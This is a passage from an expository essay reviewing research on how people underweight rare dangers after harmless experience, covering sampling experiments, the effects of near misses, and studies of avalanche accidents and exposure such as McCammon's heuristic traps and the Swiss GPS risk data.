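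Those two experiments differed both in the source of the odds and in the number of choices, since Barron and Erev's participants chose hundreds of times instead of once. To separate the two explanations, Hertwig and colleagues used sampling, in which participants gain experience but make only one choice that counts. Of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, half read the odds and half sampled. Each student worked on three of six problems, so 25 people in each group faced each problem. Each point was worth two cents.

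The table shows how often people took the first of the two options. The last column gives Barron and Erev's results with feedback, mostly as reported by Blavatskyy (2003) in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*. They are averages over 48 people and up to 400 rounds.

| First option, or second option | After reading the odds | After sampling | With feedback |
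|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% | 51% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% | 40% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% | 30% |

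(Blavatskyy's text contradicts itself about which option was the more popular in the fourth problem. The table assumes it was the certain loss, because only then do the last two columns have the correlation of 0.93 that Hertwig and colleagues report.)

The third problem is the closest to the skier's. It offers a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that usually loses nothing, occasionally loses a lot, and is slightly worse on average. Of the 25 people who read the odds, 9 took the gamble, compared with 18 of the 25 who sampled outcomes.

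In all six problems, people who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to people who read about it. The average gap was 36 percentage points, and only the second problem's gap was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The people who sampled made only one choice that counted, so the number of choices can't explain the gap. Experience made them more cautious in the fifth problem, where the rare outcome is a large win, so it doesn't always make people bolder.

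Other animals have no written odds to rely on. Hertwig and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which foraging bumblebees also responded too little to rare events and too much to common ones.

### Why small samples hide rare events

The students who sampled could press the buttons as many times as they liked, but the median was 15 presses per problem, or about seven per button. A person who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten.

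Even people who see a rare outcome may see it less often than its probability implies. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source with a 10% chance of some event, so each person should expect to see it twice. About 285 people will see it exactly twice, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never. The average over all 1,000 people is right because a few see the event four or five times, but more people underestimate the risk than overestimate it. Similarly, most of the learners in the theory section were too optimistic even when their average estimate was correct.

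In the experiment, people saw the rare outcome less often than expected in 78% of cases. That is too many for chance alone, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the way people decided when to stop. The figure was 68% in four of the problems. In the other two, the rare outcome was getting zero, which had a 20% chance, instead of winning or losing 4. There, 49 out of 50 people saw it less often than expected, although each person's chance of doing so is never above 66% with two or more presses.

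People's choices depended heavily on what they had seen. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, all twelve people who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble. Of the thirteen who saw the loss at least as often as expected, six took the gamble.

Stopping after 15 presses may have been sensible, because the better option in most of the problems was worth only 0.2 points more on average, or less than half a cent. A student would have gained very little by pressing a hundred more times to find out which option was better.

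Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives a simple formula for when a sample is too small. Since the chance of seeing no rare event in k outcomes is (1 − p)^k, most samples of that size will miss it as long as

k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p).

When an event has a 5% chance of occurring, most samples of up to 13 outcomes don't include it. For a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same is true of samples of up to 692 outcomes, and at the death rate for ski touring, of up to roughly 69,000 days.

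People who have seen many outcomes may still rely on a small sample, if they consult only a few of those outcomes when they choose. Models built on this assumption did best in a series of competitions to predict people's choices in new gambles. One reason may be that people give recent outcomes more weight. Hertwig and colleagues split each person's presses into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the earlier half predicted 59% of the final choices, and those in the later half predicted 75%.

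Blavatskyy proposes a simpler explanation: people prefer whichever option is more likely to turn out better, by any margin. A 10% chance of losing 32 turns out better than a certain loss of 3 nine times out of ten, so people take the gamble. This rule matched the majority's choice in seven of Barron and Erev's problems. In the eighth, it predicted no preference, and people split 51% to 49%.

A learner who followed Blavatskyy's rule would take any risk that usually turned out well, however bad the rare loss. But the rule can't explain why people choose differently from description than from experience, because it makes the same prediction for both. People who read about the 10% chance of losing 32 mostly refused it. So if people use the rule, something about learning by pressing buttons must lead them to it. Small samples could do this, because a person who remembers only one outcome of each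 option and picks the better one will usually choose the option that wins more often.

### Would knowing the odds close the gap?

Hertwig and colleagues' two groups had different information. A student who presses a button seven times and sees seven zeros doesn't know that a loss of 32 is possible, while a student who reads the odds does. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* objects that most of the evidence for a gap between the two kinds of decision came from comparing designs that differ in what people know as well as in how they learned it. If missing information fully explains the gap, people who sample are reasoning normally from incomplete data, and there is no special psychology of experience to explain.

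Much of the evidence on sampling supports this objection. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, 72% of the sampling group gambled, against 36% of those who had read the odds. Among the thirteen people in the sampling group who saw the loss at least as often as expected, the share who gambled was 46%. The remaining gap of ten points could easily be chance in groups this small.

Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig (2018) checked this on a far larger scale in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people from sampling experiments. Small, unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

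Robin Cubitt, Orestis Kopsacheilis and Chris Starmer (2020) tested four possible causes of the gap between choices made after sampling and choices made after reading the odds: biased samples, dislike of unknown odds, the format of the information, and memory. Only biased samples had a significant effect when each cause was considered separately. They also fitted a model to the choices, and the results suggested that a smaller gap might exist even without any difference in information, but that people generally *over*weighted rare events, even after sampling. The term "underweighting" may therefore be misleading for people who have seen a representative sample, although they may still give rare events less weight than people who read the odds.

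In repeated choice with feedback, by contrast, the effect persists even when people know the odds. Erev describes an experiment from 2017 in which people who had read the odds chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 shekel and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. For the first five rounds they saw no results, and they took the gamble 49% of the time. From the sixth round on, they saw the results of both options. After five rounds of this feedback, they took the gamble 65% of the time.

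They already knew the odds, so those five rounds could not have taught them anything new about them. But with a 1 in 20 chance of a loss each round, 77% of people on average would see no loss in five rounds. The size of the shift also fits the small-sample account. If each person recalled eight past outcomes at random and picked the option with the better average, they would take the gamble 66% of the time, because 66% of such samples contain no loss.

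The shift is modest, from 49% to 65%, and the two options were equally good on average, so it didn't leave people worse off on average. Still, it means that telling people the odds may not determine how they behave. A skier who has read the accident statistics and then comes home safely from forty tours has both the description and the experience, and in this experiment experience influenced choices more than description did.

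Feedback can also make people more cautious, through the hot stove effect. This could happen in Barron and Erev's design, because people saw only the payoff from the button they pressed. Erev's participants saw both results in every round, which rules this out. When people see only the chosen result and the rare event is bad, the hot stove effect discourages gambling while the rarity of the bad event encourages it, and the share of people who gamble depends on the relative strength of the two effects.

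### Overestimating a risk and taking it anyway

*The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) tested whether people who underweight a rare loss also believe it to be unlikely. Twenty-four students each chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same expected loss. After each choice, they saw the outcomes of both options. In the last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the large loss would come up next.

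The students' average estimate was 27%, well above the roughly 16% they had observed so far. At 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, almost twice the certain loss. They still took it in 80% of those rounds, and in 74% of all 100 rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students individually overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if they underweighted it, and none did the reverse, so the mismatch did not come from averaging worried students with reckless ones.

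The 80% is less surprising given the sequence of outcomes, which was the same for everyone. Barron and Yechiam selected it because it contained exactly 15 large losses. Ten of these fell in the first 50 rounds and five in the last 50. In the second half, always gambling therefore lost 100 points and always taking the certain loss lost 150, so students who kept gambling were making the better choice, whether or not they could have known it.

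A second experiment removed this problem. Forty students made 400 choices each, and a computer drew every outcome at random. In one version, they chose between a certain loss of 1.3 points and a gamble that lost 1 point 85% of the time and 3 points otherwise. The other version added four points to every payoff, so all the outcomes were gains. The students estimated the chance of the bad outcome at 22%, while the true figure was 15%, and they took the gamble in 81% of the last 200 rounds. They would have seen the bad outcome about 60 times by the end, so they were familiar with it.

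Random error probably explains part of why estimates are too high. An estimate of a 5% risk can be too low by at most five points but too high by 95, so random errors push the average up. Memory may add to this, because rare and dramatic events come to mind easily. Overestimates outside the laboratory can be very large. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which American teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when it was really 0.04%.

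The choices are harder to interpret. A person who estimates a 27% risk and takes it anyway may be relying on a few recent outcomes instead of the estimate, but they may also dislike sure losses or find the gamble more interesting. A choice is evidence of underweighting only if the researcher assumes that people want the best average result, and when two options are equally good, even a slight taste for gambling would look like underweighting. Experiments with rare gains help separate these explanations. In Barron and Erev's study, people avoided a 10% chance of winning 32 and accepted a 10% chance of losing 32, but they accepted a 90% chance of winning 10 and avoided a 90% chance of losing 10. Underweighting fits all four results, while no single taste for risk, or for risking losses, does.

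In 36 of 49 rounds, students who gave higher estimates of the loss were less likely to gamble. Their beliefs therefore had some influence on which students were more cautious, even though a majority took more risk than their own estimates could justify.

A questionnaire may therefore not detect that sparse catastrophic feedback has taught people to treat a risky action as safe. A skier who says that avalanches are a serious danger on her favourite slope, and even exaggerates the danger, may still choose the slope as if the danger hardly existed.

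### What people do after a loss

Under the simple learning rule in the theory section, a learner is most cautious right after a disaster and then steadily becomes less cautious. People only partly follow this pattern.

Barron and Yechiam's students became more careful right after a large loss. Over all 100 rounds, they gambled 56% of the time in the round after a large loss, compared with 77% after a round without one. Yet they thought another loss was less likely at that point, putting the chance at 18% right after a loss and 28% otherwise. Barron and Yechiam report the same combination outside the laboratory, where people behaved more cautiously just after a suicide bombing even though they thought the risk had gone down.

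People may expect a streak to continue or reverse depending on what they think is causing it. In an experiment cited by Barron and Yechiam, Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer (2004) found that people expect streaks to continue when the outcomes reflect human performance, and to reverse when the outcomes come from a device such as a roulette wheel. If this carries over to the mountains, a skier who credits her skill for a streak without harm will expect it to continue. One who credits luck may start to feel that an accident is due, though her past luck doesn't make one more likely.

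Erev summarises data from 128 people who chose 100 times between a sure payoff of zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. They were most willing to gamble three rounds after a rare loss and most careful 11 to 16 rounds after it. Erev calls this the *wavy recency effect*, and a learner whose memory simply fades would not show it.

Erev favours the explanation that people look for past situations that resemble the present one and do what worked best then. Suppose the gamble pays 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 10 points otherwise, and a person has played 63 rounds. If the last three rounds were all harmless, about 44 earlier moments looked the same, and a sample that large usually includes some losses. If one of the last three rounds was a loss, fewer than five earlier moments looked the same. With so few, the chance that the gamble did well in them is about 60%, compared with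 just under 50% after three harmless rounds. So a recent disaster can put people in an unusual situation, where they have little relevant experience and most of it is reassuring.

Relying on similar past moments can be sensible. In another of Erev's examples, an option loses 1 point three times in a row, then wins 2, and repeats this pattern. Its average is negative, but a person who notices the pattern will choose it only when it is about to win. The habit causes trouble when outcomes are independent, because there is no pattern to use. Snow is between these two cases. A weak layer can persist for weeks and then heal, so skiers have good reason to look for similarities between days. But they need to compare the snowpack, and the outcomes of their last few tours are a poor substitute for that.

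### Near misses

In the button experiments, a harmless round gives no sign that a disaster almost happened. Real hazards also produce near misses, in which only chance prevented a disaster. A near miss provides more information than an ordinary safe day, so in principle people should be able to learn caution from it without suffering a disaster.

Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people use this opportunity. In their first experiment, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but quite differently after a failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

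In a second set of experiments, people who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt that the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily reduced their estimate of the probability of failure. If they had taken more risk because they saw the near misses as evidence of a smaller danger, they should have lowered that estimate too, so their choice may have been a mistake. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, such as the link between this situation and a good result, while the estimate comes from applying rules. This explanation is speculative, but it fits with Barron and Yechiam's students, whose choices also did not match their estimates.

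In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found a similar effect with natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, participants who had been through a near miss bought less insurance than others, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened. The participants included specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as members of the public, so expertise did not obviously prevent the effect.

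The effect of hearing about a near miss depends on how it is described, so these results don't necessarily mean that people should hear less about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) compared three groups facing a hurricane. One had no information about earlier storms, one knew of a near miss that had done no damage, and one knew of a near miss with vivid signs of harm. People who knew of the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They were as willing to take risks in general as the other groups, but they felt more optimistic, which explained at least part of the difference in their behavior.

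Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin had explained the contrast in a 2012 paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People can see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which suggests the system is resilient, or as a disaster that almost happened, which suggests it is vulnerable. The first interpretation led people to take more risk, and the second counteracted this effect. The pattern held for households deciding whether to evacuate, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

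A small example shows what the reassuring interpretation leaves out. Suppose that ten storms have hit a house. In three of them a large tree fell in the garden, and each time it missed the house. A falling tree that size has an even chance of hitting. An owner who counts damage has a record of zero in ten. An owner who counts falling trees reasons that three storms in ten bring one down and that half of those trees will hit the house, so the risk is

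0.3 × 0.5 = 15% per storm.

Both owners have seen the same storms. The first counts a near miss as one more harmless trial, which lowers the estimated risk. The second estimates separately how often a dangerous event happens and how often it ends badly. A near miss is evidence that dangerous events are more frequent, and at most weak evidence that they end badly less often. If it is well established that a falling tree has an even chance of missing, three misses should not change the second estimate, because three trees in a row will miss one time in eight by luck alone.

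The reassuring interpretation is sometimes correct. If the trees missed the house because they were too far away to reach it, the owner has learned something true about the house, and those events were not near misses. So people need to know why nothing happened before they can tell whether to be reassured. After a hurricane, the owner can examine the fallen trees, but skiers in avalanche terrain don't notice most of their near misses, which is a likely reason they learn so little from them.

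### From points to lethal risks

Most of this evidence comes from students gambling with small sums. In Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, each large loss cost a student less than four US cents. The students started with a fee of 28 shekels and left with about 25. A person might well gamble with four cents out of boredom and still refuse a comparable gamble with their life. The near-miss experiments described much larger dangers, but these were hypothetical, so participants who chose to stay were at no risk of drowning.

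The gambles also offered options with the same average value, so a small influence was enough to change most people's choices, and the experimenter could measure the change. But experiments like this can't show how much average value people would sacrifice. A preference for the riskier of two equally good buttons doesn't show that someone would accept a risk of death that no ski run could justify.

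Hertwig and colleagues set the cutoff for a rare outcome at 20%, which they acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary. Their rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%, which is 2,500 times the daily death rate for ski touring. People in the laboratory could have come closer to the truth by sampling or remembering more. A skier can't go on enough tours to estimate her risk this way, so the gap found in the laboratory may matter less to her than the lack of information.

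Short sessions also leave out slow changes. During a half-hour button-pressing task, participants don't become more skilled, move on to steeper slopes, or join friends who take more risks than they do. The odds stay fixed, and each round is independent of the last.

Participants in the experiments also recover from every loss, so each one makes their next choice better informed. A student who loses 20 points remembers the loss when pressing a button again, whereas someone killed by a risky action can't learn from it.

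## Avalanche accident and exposure records

After an avalanche accident, investigators often record where the victims went, who was with them and which signs of danger were clearly visible. Unlike games played for a few cents, these reports show how people behave when their lives are at stake. But they don't cover days without accidents.

The best-known analyses of the American reports are by Ian McCammon, who wanted to know whether avalanche courses make people safer. One case that troubled him happened on 12 January 1993, when three skiers who had just finished a two-day avalanche course left the marked boundary of the Vail ski area in Colorado. The ski patrol had warned them, and fresh slides were in view. They chose a steep gully loaded with wind-blown snow and triggered an avalanche that killed one of them.

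### Counting the signs of danger

In 2000, McCammon, in *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, analysed 344 accidents in which he could tell how much training the best-trained member of the party had. He gave each accident a *hazard score*, with one point for each of seven signs:

- a forecast of high or extreme danger
- an obvious avalanche path
- obvious loading by wind
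- other avalanches in the last 48 hours
- collapsing, cracking or hollow-sounding snow
- a thaw or rain
- a terrain trap, meaning a feature such as a gully that makes a slide more harmful

He also counted up to six precautions, such as wearing avalanche beacons or exposing as few people as possible at a time. He divided the hazard score by one plus that number to measure relative risk.

| Best training in the party | Median hazard score | Median precautions | Relative risk |
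|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Aware of avalanches, no course | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Basic (at least a one- or two-day course) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Advanced (several courses and years of experience) | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Parties with basic training exposed themselves to more hazard than any other group, and chance alone would produce such a large difference from the untrained parties less than 1% of the time. They made up for it by taking more precautions, but how far is uncertain because the risk formula is only a convention. For example, it assumes that the first precaution halves the risk, whichever precaution it is.

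McCammon offered several explanations for the high score. People whose course taught them to dread avalanches may watch their friends ski dangerous slopes unharmed, decide that the instructor exaggerated, and take some risks themselves to get a better estimate. He called this *recalibration*. A newly trained person may also try to judge slopes by intuition, as experts do, with little more to go on than "I high marked this slope last week-end and nothing happened". (High-marking is riding a snowmobile as far up a slope as it will go.) Both explanations involve learning from harmless outcomes, but a third, *risk homeostasis*, does not. According to this theory, people aim for a steady level of risk, so they use the safety they gain from a course to ski more dangerous slopes, which they could do even if they judged the danger correctly.

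Many avalanche victims had ignored obvious danger, and McCammon suspected that rules of thumb that work well in daily life had misled them. He called these *heuristic traps*. In *Evidence of Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2002), he looked for four of them using a database of 622 accidents, 598 of which he used to compare exposure to hazard. His *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2004) extended the analysis to six traps and 715 accidents between 1972 and 2003.

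He also widened the definitions of some danger signs to include a forecast of "considerable" danger and more than 15 centimetres of new snow. The average accident had 3.3 of the seven signs, and nearly three-quarters had at least three. The share of accidents known to have none of the signs fell from about 4% in 2000 to zero in 2004. The wider definitions probably explain some of that fall, and they would also make many harmless days look more dangerous.

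The hazard score was now about the same at every level of training, so the high score for basic training in 2000 may have resulted from the smaller sample or the narrower definitions. Training still hadn't kept these victims away from obvious danger. Almost half of the parties whose training was known included someone who had taken a course.

To look for each trap, McCammon compared the hazard scores of accidents with and without a cue for it.

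| Trap | Accidents compared | Which had the higher hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 211 in familiar terrain, 56 in unfamiliar | Familiar terrain, mainly for parties with advanced training |
| Consistency | 253 with strong commitment to a goal, 138 with little | Strong commitment |
| Acceptance | 109 parties of men and women, 371 of men only | Mixed parties |
| Expert halo | 133 with a clear leader, 465 without one or unclear | Clear leader, mainly when the leader had little training |
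| Social facilitation | 211 that had met other people, 97 that had not | Parties that had met others, if they had formal training |
| Scarcity | 31 on untracked slopes, 180 on tracked, all after meeting others | Untracked slopes |

All six cues were associated with higher scores, and the more cues an accident had, the higher its score tended to be. The correlation was 0.42 overall and 0.56 for parties with advanced training. Some of this association may be due to differences in reporting, since, as McCammon pointed out, thorough reports tend to mention both more cues and more signs of danger. The expert halo comparison looks especially vulnerable to this problem, because an accident is counted as having no leader if a thin report never mentions one. The familiarity comparison is less vulnerable, because it included only reports that stated whether the terrain was familiar or unfamiliar.

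### Familiar slopes

Of the six cues, familiarity is the closest to learning from repeated exposure without harm. Doug Child, a skier from Bozeman, Montana, had a favourite run on Saddle Peak, the journalist Bay Stephens reports. By February 2010 he had skied it perhaps a hundred times and considered it safe. One morning, while he waited at the top for his partner to get ready, a piece of the overhanging snow along the ridge broke off and triggered an avalanche 1,000 feet wide. It took all the snow from the shoulder they had been about to ski.

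By the rule of three, a hundred harmless runs put an upper bound of about 3% on the risk per run, provided that conditions stay the same. Conditions had changed, and the local avalanche centre had called that winter's snowpack the least stable in more than twenty years. Child's later behaviour resembles the hot stove effect. He stayed away from Saddle Peak for over a year and a half, and when Stephens wrote about him, he still left the ski area on that side only on special occasions.

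McCammon's result suggests that Child's confidence was not unusual. Across all groups, victims in familiar terrain had exposed themselves to significantly more signs of danger than those in unfamiliar terrain. The difference was largest for parties with advanced training. Their training seemed to help on unfamiliar ground, but they accepted about as much hazard on familiar ground as people with little or no training. McCammon concluded that they had greatly overestimated how much safer familiar slopes were.

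This result rests on few accidents, because only 72 of the parties had advanced training. If about a fifth of those were in unfamiliar terrain, as in the whole comparison, that leaves at most 15 accidents to compare with the rest. McCammon also tested six cues at four levels of training and counted a difference as "marginally significant" if chance would produce it up to 10% of the time, so two or three of the 24 comparisons would pass by luck. The familiarity result for advanced training met his stricter 5% standard, but the summary of the 2002 study doesn't list familiarity among the significant traps.

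The meaning of "familiar" is also unclear. *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education* (Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues, 2020) asks how many visits make a slope familiar, whether only one member of the party needs to know it, and whether the word applies to a single run or a whole valley. Someone who skied a slope once in spring has very different evidence about it from someone who has skied it every week since December. Johnson and colleagues add that familiarity may simply be habit. A skier who follows the usual track uphill without thinking hasn't necessarily concluded anything about the snow.

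### What accident files leave out

The larger problem is that an accident file contains no uneventful trips, so it can't be used alone to compare the risk per trip in familiar and unfamiliar terrain. McCammon argues, partly from the large number of accidents on familiar slopes, that his advanced parties overestimated how safe those slopes were. Of the accidents he could classify, 79% were in familiar terrain. If 79% of all trips were also to familiar terrain, the risk per trip was the same in both kinds of terrain. If the share was 90%, a familiar trip was less than half as risky as an unfamiliar one, and if it was 60%, two and a half times as risky.

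Comparing hazard scores avoids this difficulty but has another. In a hypothetical example, people make 1,000 trips to familiar slopes and 1,000 to unfamiliar ones. In each group, half the trips take place on days with two signs of danger and half on days with five. On five-sign days, 2% of trips to either kind of slope end in an accident. On two-sign days, 1% of trips to unfamiliar slopes do, but only 0.2% of trips to familiar ones, because people who know the terrain avoid the few bad spots.

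| | Accidents on two-sign days | Accidents on five-sign days | Average hazard score of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar slopes | 5 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Familiar slopes | 1 | 10 | 4.7 |

In this example, the accidents on familiar slopes have a higher average hazard score, as in McCammon's data, even though the skiers went out in the same conditions in both places and familiarity made them safer. Familiarity prevented most of the accidents on mild days, so the recorded accidents on familiar slopes happened mainly on dangerous days. Skiers might also choose slopes they know when the danger is high, which would raise the score too. McCammon's data can't separate these possibilities from complacency.

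Johnson and colleagues make this argument more generally. If 75% of backcountry skiers are men, most victims will be men even if men are no more reckless than women. If people who take courses also ski more often, they will have more accidents unless training fully offsets the extra days. Perhaps 99% of skiers use the same rules of thumb as the victims and come home safely. Johnson and colleagues also object that McCammon's analysis pools three decades in which equipment, forecasts and courses all changed, and that hindsight makes danger look more obvious than it was. McCammon tried to limit the effect of hindsight by choosing signs that rescuers and investigators could see for themselves. That doesn't entirely remove it, because a slope is easier to recognise as an avalanche path after it has avalanched.

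McCammon acknowledged the main limitation himself in 2004, writing that accident data could show only correlations and that the victims might be unusually prone to poor decisions. The six traps then became a standard part of avalanche courses, with little critical review for more than fifteen years. Johnson and colleagues blame this on avalanche educators more than on McCammon.

### Risk per tour

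Surveys can supply the exposure that accident files lack. Winkler, Fischer and Techel (2016), in *Avalanche Risk in Winter Backcountry Touring*, drew on three surveys of Swiss sporting habits with 23,000 participants in all. From the answers they could estimate the risk per touring day. (Kurt Winkler is an avalanche researcher and not the Winkler who studied contrast agents.)

Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken*, showed how the risk varies with the forecast. They took GPS tracks from 7,355 Swiss tours over 14 winters, placed a point every ten metres along each track, and counted each point in avalanche terrain as an event-free passage. They then compared these points with 784 reported accidents, using the danger level that the Swiss forecast gave for each place and day.

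| Forecast danger | Accidents | GPS points in avalanche terrain | Risk relative to low danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 532,022 | 1 |
| Moderate | 353 | 1,183,560 | 5.5 |
| Considerable | 401 | 421,033 | 17.5 |
| High | 1 | 1,056 | 17.4 |

An analyst with only the accident column would see 14% more accidents at considerable danger than at moderate danger and might conclude that the two are nearly equal. For the same distance travelled, the risk at considerable danger was 3.2 times as high, because people skied much less on those days. (The single accident at high danger says almost nothing, since the true relative risk there could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 127.)

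These are relative risks, because the researchers had only a small sample of all tours and could not calculate the risk of a single one. The average of ten deaths per million ski-touring days can be used to estimate absolute risks roughly. If a typical day includes the same distance in avalanche terrain at each danger level, and accidents are equally deadly, there are about 1.5 deaths per million days at low danger, 8 at moderate and 26 at considerable.

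Forty days at low danger involve about as much risk as two days at considerable danger. A skier who goes out mostly when the forecast danger is low can therefore have a long run of harmless days that hardly test her judgment. Skiers who know a slope well also usually don't remember what the forecast was on each visit.

The Swiss study shows how dangerous the conditions were, but not what the skiers had learned. Most of the tracks came from mountaineering websites, which shared them anonymously, so Winkler and colleagues couldn't tell whether a skier was visiting for the first time or had been there many times. People who publish their tracks may also differ from those who don't.

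### Did people believe they were safe?

If harmless experience leads people to underestimate the danger, avalanches should surprise them, and should surprise experienced people more than their knowledge would suggest. The Utah Avalanche Center asked people who had reported that someone in their party triggered an avalanche whether it had surprised them, and 489 answered between October 2020 and April 2025.

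Overall, 9% had been completely surprised by the avalanche, 36% had been somewhat surprised, 38% had expected it, and 17% had triggered it on purpose. When asked about details such as the avalanche's depth or width, 60% had been surprised by something, including 68% of those who rated their experience as intermediate, 59% of the advanced and 52% of the experts. After adjustment for age, days skied per winter and several other factors, the differences between experience levels could have been due to chance. Respondents over 50 were not significantly more surprised than younger ones.

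The survey therefore gives no sign that experience makes people blind to the danger, but it can't rule this out, because everyone in the sample had triggered an avalanche and survived to report it, the center couldn't tell how many people had declined to answer, and experts may be reluctant to admit they were surprised. Still, more than half of these people had expected or intended the avalanche, so they weren't there because they believed the slope was safe. Similarly, in McCammon's accident files, nearly two-thirds of the parties with known training were at least aware of avalanche hazard, though they may still have underestimated it.

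Experiments with imaginary slopes come closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. Johnson and colleagues describe two. In 2010, Nate Furman and colleagues asked 266 students on introductory avalanche courses how likely they would be to ski a series of slopes, varying the danger forecast and the cues for McCammon's traps. In 2017, Davide Marengo and colleagues put similar questions to 376 people in northern Italy. In both studies, the forecast influenced people's answers most, but they were also more willing to ski a slope they were told they knew.

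This is evidence that familiarity affects willingness when the forecast is held constant. Neither study included enough detail about the earlier visits to work out how much safer the imaginary slope should have seemed, so it is unclear whether the effect reflects a mistake.

The rising age of victims has prompted a similar debate. In *How old are the people who die in avalanches?*, Peitzsch, Boilen and colleagues (2019) found that the median age of Americans killed in avalanches rose from 27 in 1950–1989 to 33 in 1990–2018. "Aren't we supposed to get smarter as we get older?" Peitzsch asked in the Flathead Beacon article *The Rising Age of Avalanche Victims*.

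Jordy Hendrikx, a snow scientist quoted by Stephens, suggests that experience may be part of the problem. By their forties, skiers have had years of harmless days that seem to confirm their good judgment. Another explanation in the article is that backcountry skiing is expensive and middle-aged people can better afford it. If skiers as a group have grown older, the victims will be older too, even if age doesn't affect anyone's risk.

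In McCammon's 2004 figures, the victims' parties with no training had a mean age of 24, and those with advanced training 33 or 34. A shift from untrained to trained victims would therefore also raise the average age, even if nobody became more careless as they got older. Such a shift did happen, at least among skiers and snowboarders. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need the ages and experience of the people who returned alive, for the whole period since 1950.

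### Do people drift towards riskier terrain?

Most research on this question is recent. *A scoping review of human factors in avalanche decision-making* (Hetland, Hetland and colleagues, 2024) found 70 relevant peer-reviewed papers among nearly 13,000 records up to the end of 2022, and 55 of the 70 were published since 2012. The main analysis leaves out conference papers, such as McCammon's from 2000 and 2002, because their quality varied widely.

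The review sorts studies by method. GPS tracks and field observation record what people do, surveys and choices between imaginary slopes record what people say they would do, and accident reports record behaviour only when it went wrong. This matters because the best tests of McCammon's cues outside accident files have used imaginary slopes. Johnson and colleagues found few such tests, and both of the ones they examined in detail measured what people said they would do.

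In *Tracking decision-making of backcountry users using GPS tracks and participant surveys* (Hendrikx, Johnson and Mannberg, 2022), volunteers recorded 770 tours with a phone app and answered questions about themselves. Those who called themselves experts had more avalanche education than the others and spent more time both in avalanche terrain overall and in its most serious class.

Years of harmless skiing could produce this pattern by drawing people towards more dangerous slopes. But people who love steep slopes may also be more likely to stay in the sport long enough to become experts, and experts may be better at choosing the days when steep slopes are safe. The study compares different people, so it can't show whether anyone's choice of slopes changed with experience. It also couldn't check whether the experts' judgment was good enough for their terrain, because at ten deaths per million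 days, the expected number of deaths in 770 tours is 0.008.

Each kind of record lacks something that another has. The accident files include accidents and some information about the victims but no uneventful trips. The Swiss study includes accidents and uneventful trips but has no information about the skiers. Hendrikx and colleagues recorded skiers and their trips but almost no accidents. Even a study that followed the same skiers over many winters would probably have to measure their exposure to dangerous terrain instead of their accidents, because thousands of skiers would still have too few accidents to analyse.

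McCammon and McNeil (2024), in *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents*, examined 240 fatal accidents to skiers and snowboarders over fifty years. Among the victims, parties that knew nothing about avalanches became rare, while parties that were actively trying to manage the risk became common. A growing share of these risk-managing parties were caught on the slopes identified in the day's forecast as the most dangerous, reaching over 90% in recent years. More than 60% were on such slopes in obvious avalanche paths above terrain traps. McCammon and McNeil suspect growing overconfidence.

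Better forecasting could produce part of the same trend. The Swiss study found that slopes at the elevations and facing the directions listed in the forecast were 5.8 times as risky as other slopes. If skiers spend half their time on the listed slopes, 85% of accidents will happen there. If an earlier, cruder forecast had listed slopes that were only twice as risky as the rest, the share would have been 67%. As forecasters get better at predicting where avalanches will happen, a larger share of accidents will occur in the places they list, even if people don't change where they ski. McCammon and McNeil had no record of where skiers went on days without accidents, so they couldn't separate the two causes.

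McCammon himself now has doubts about explaining accidents by faulty decisions. In *Beyond decision making*, a talk to outdoor risk managers, McCammon (2025) said the evidence that teaching about human factors works is inconclusive, with some hints that it may be counterproductive. He suggested asking "Why did that action make sense in that moment?" instead of why victims didn't decide better. His proposed answer, which draws on research on industrial accidents, is that people set themselves more ambitious goals and feel pressure to be efficient, which together gradually move them towards the edge of what is safe.

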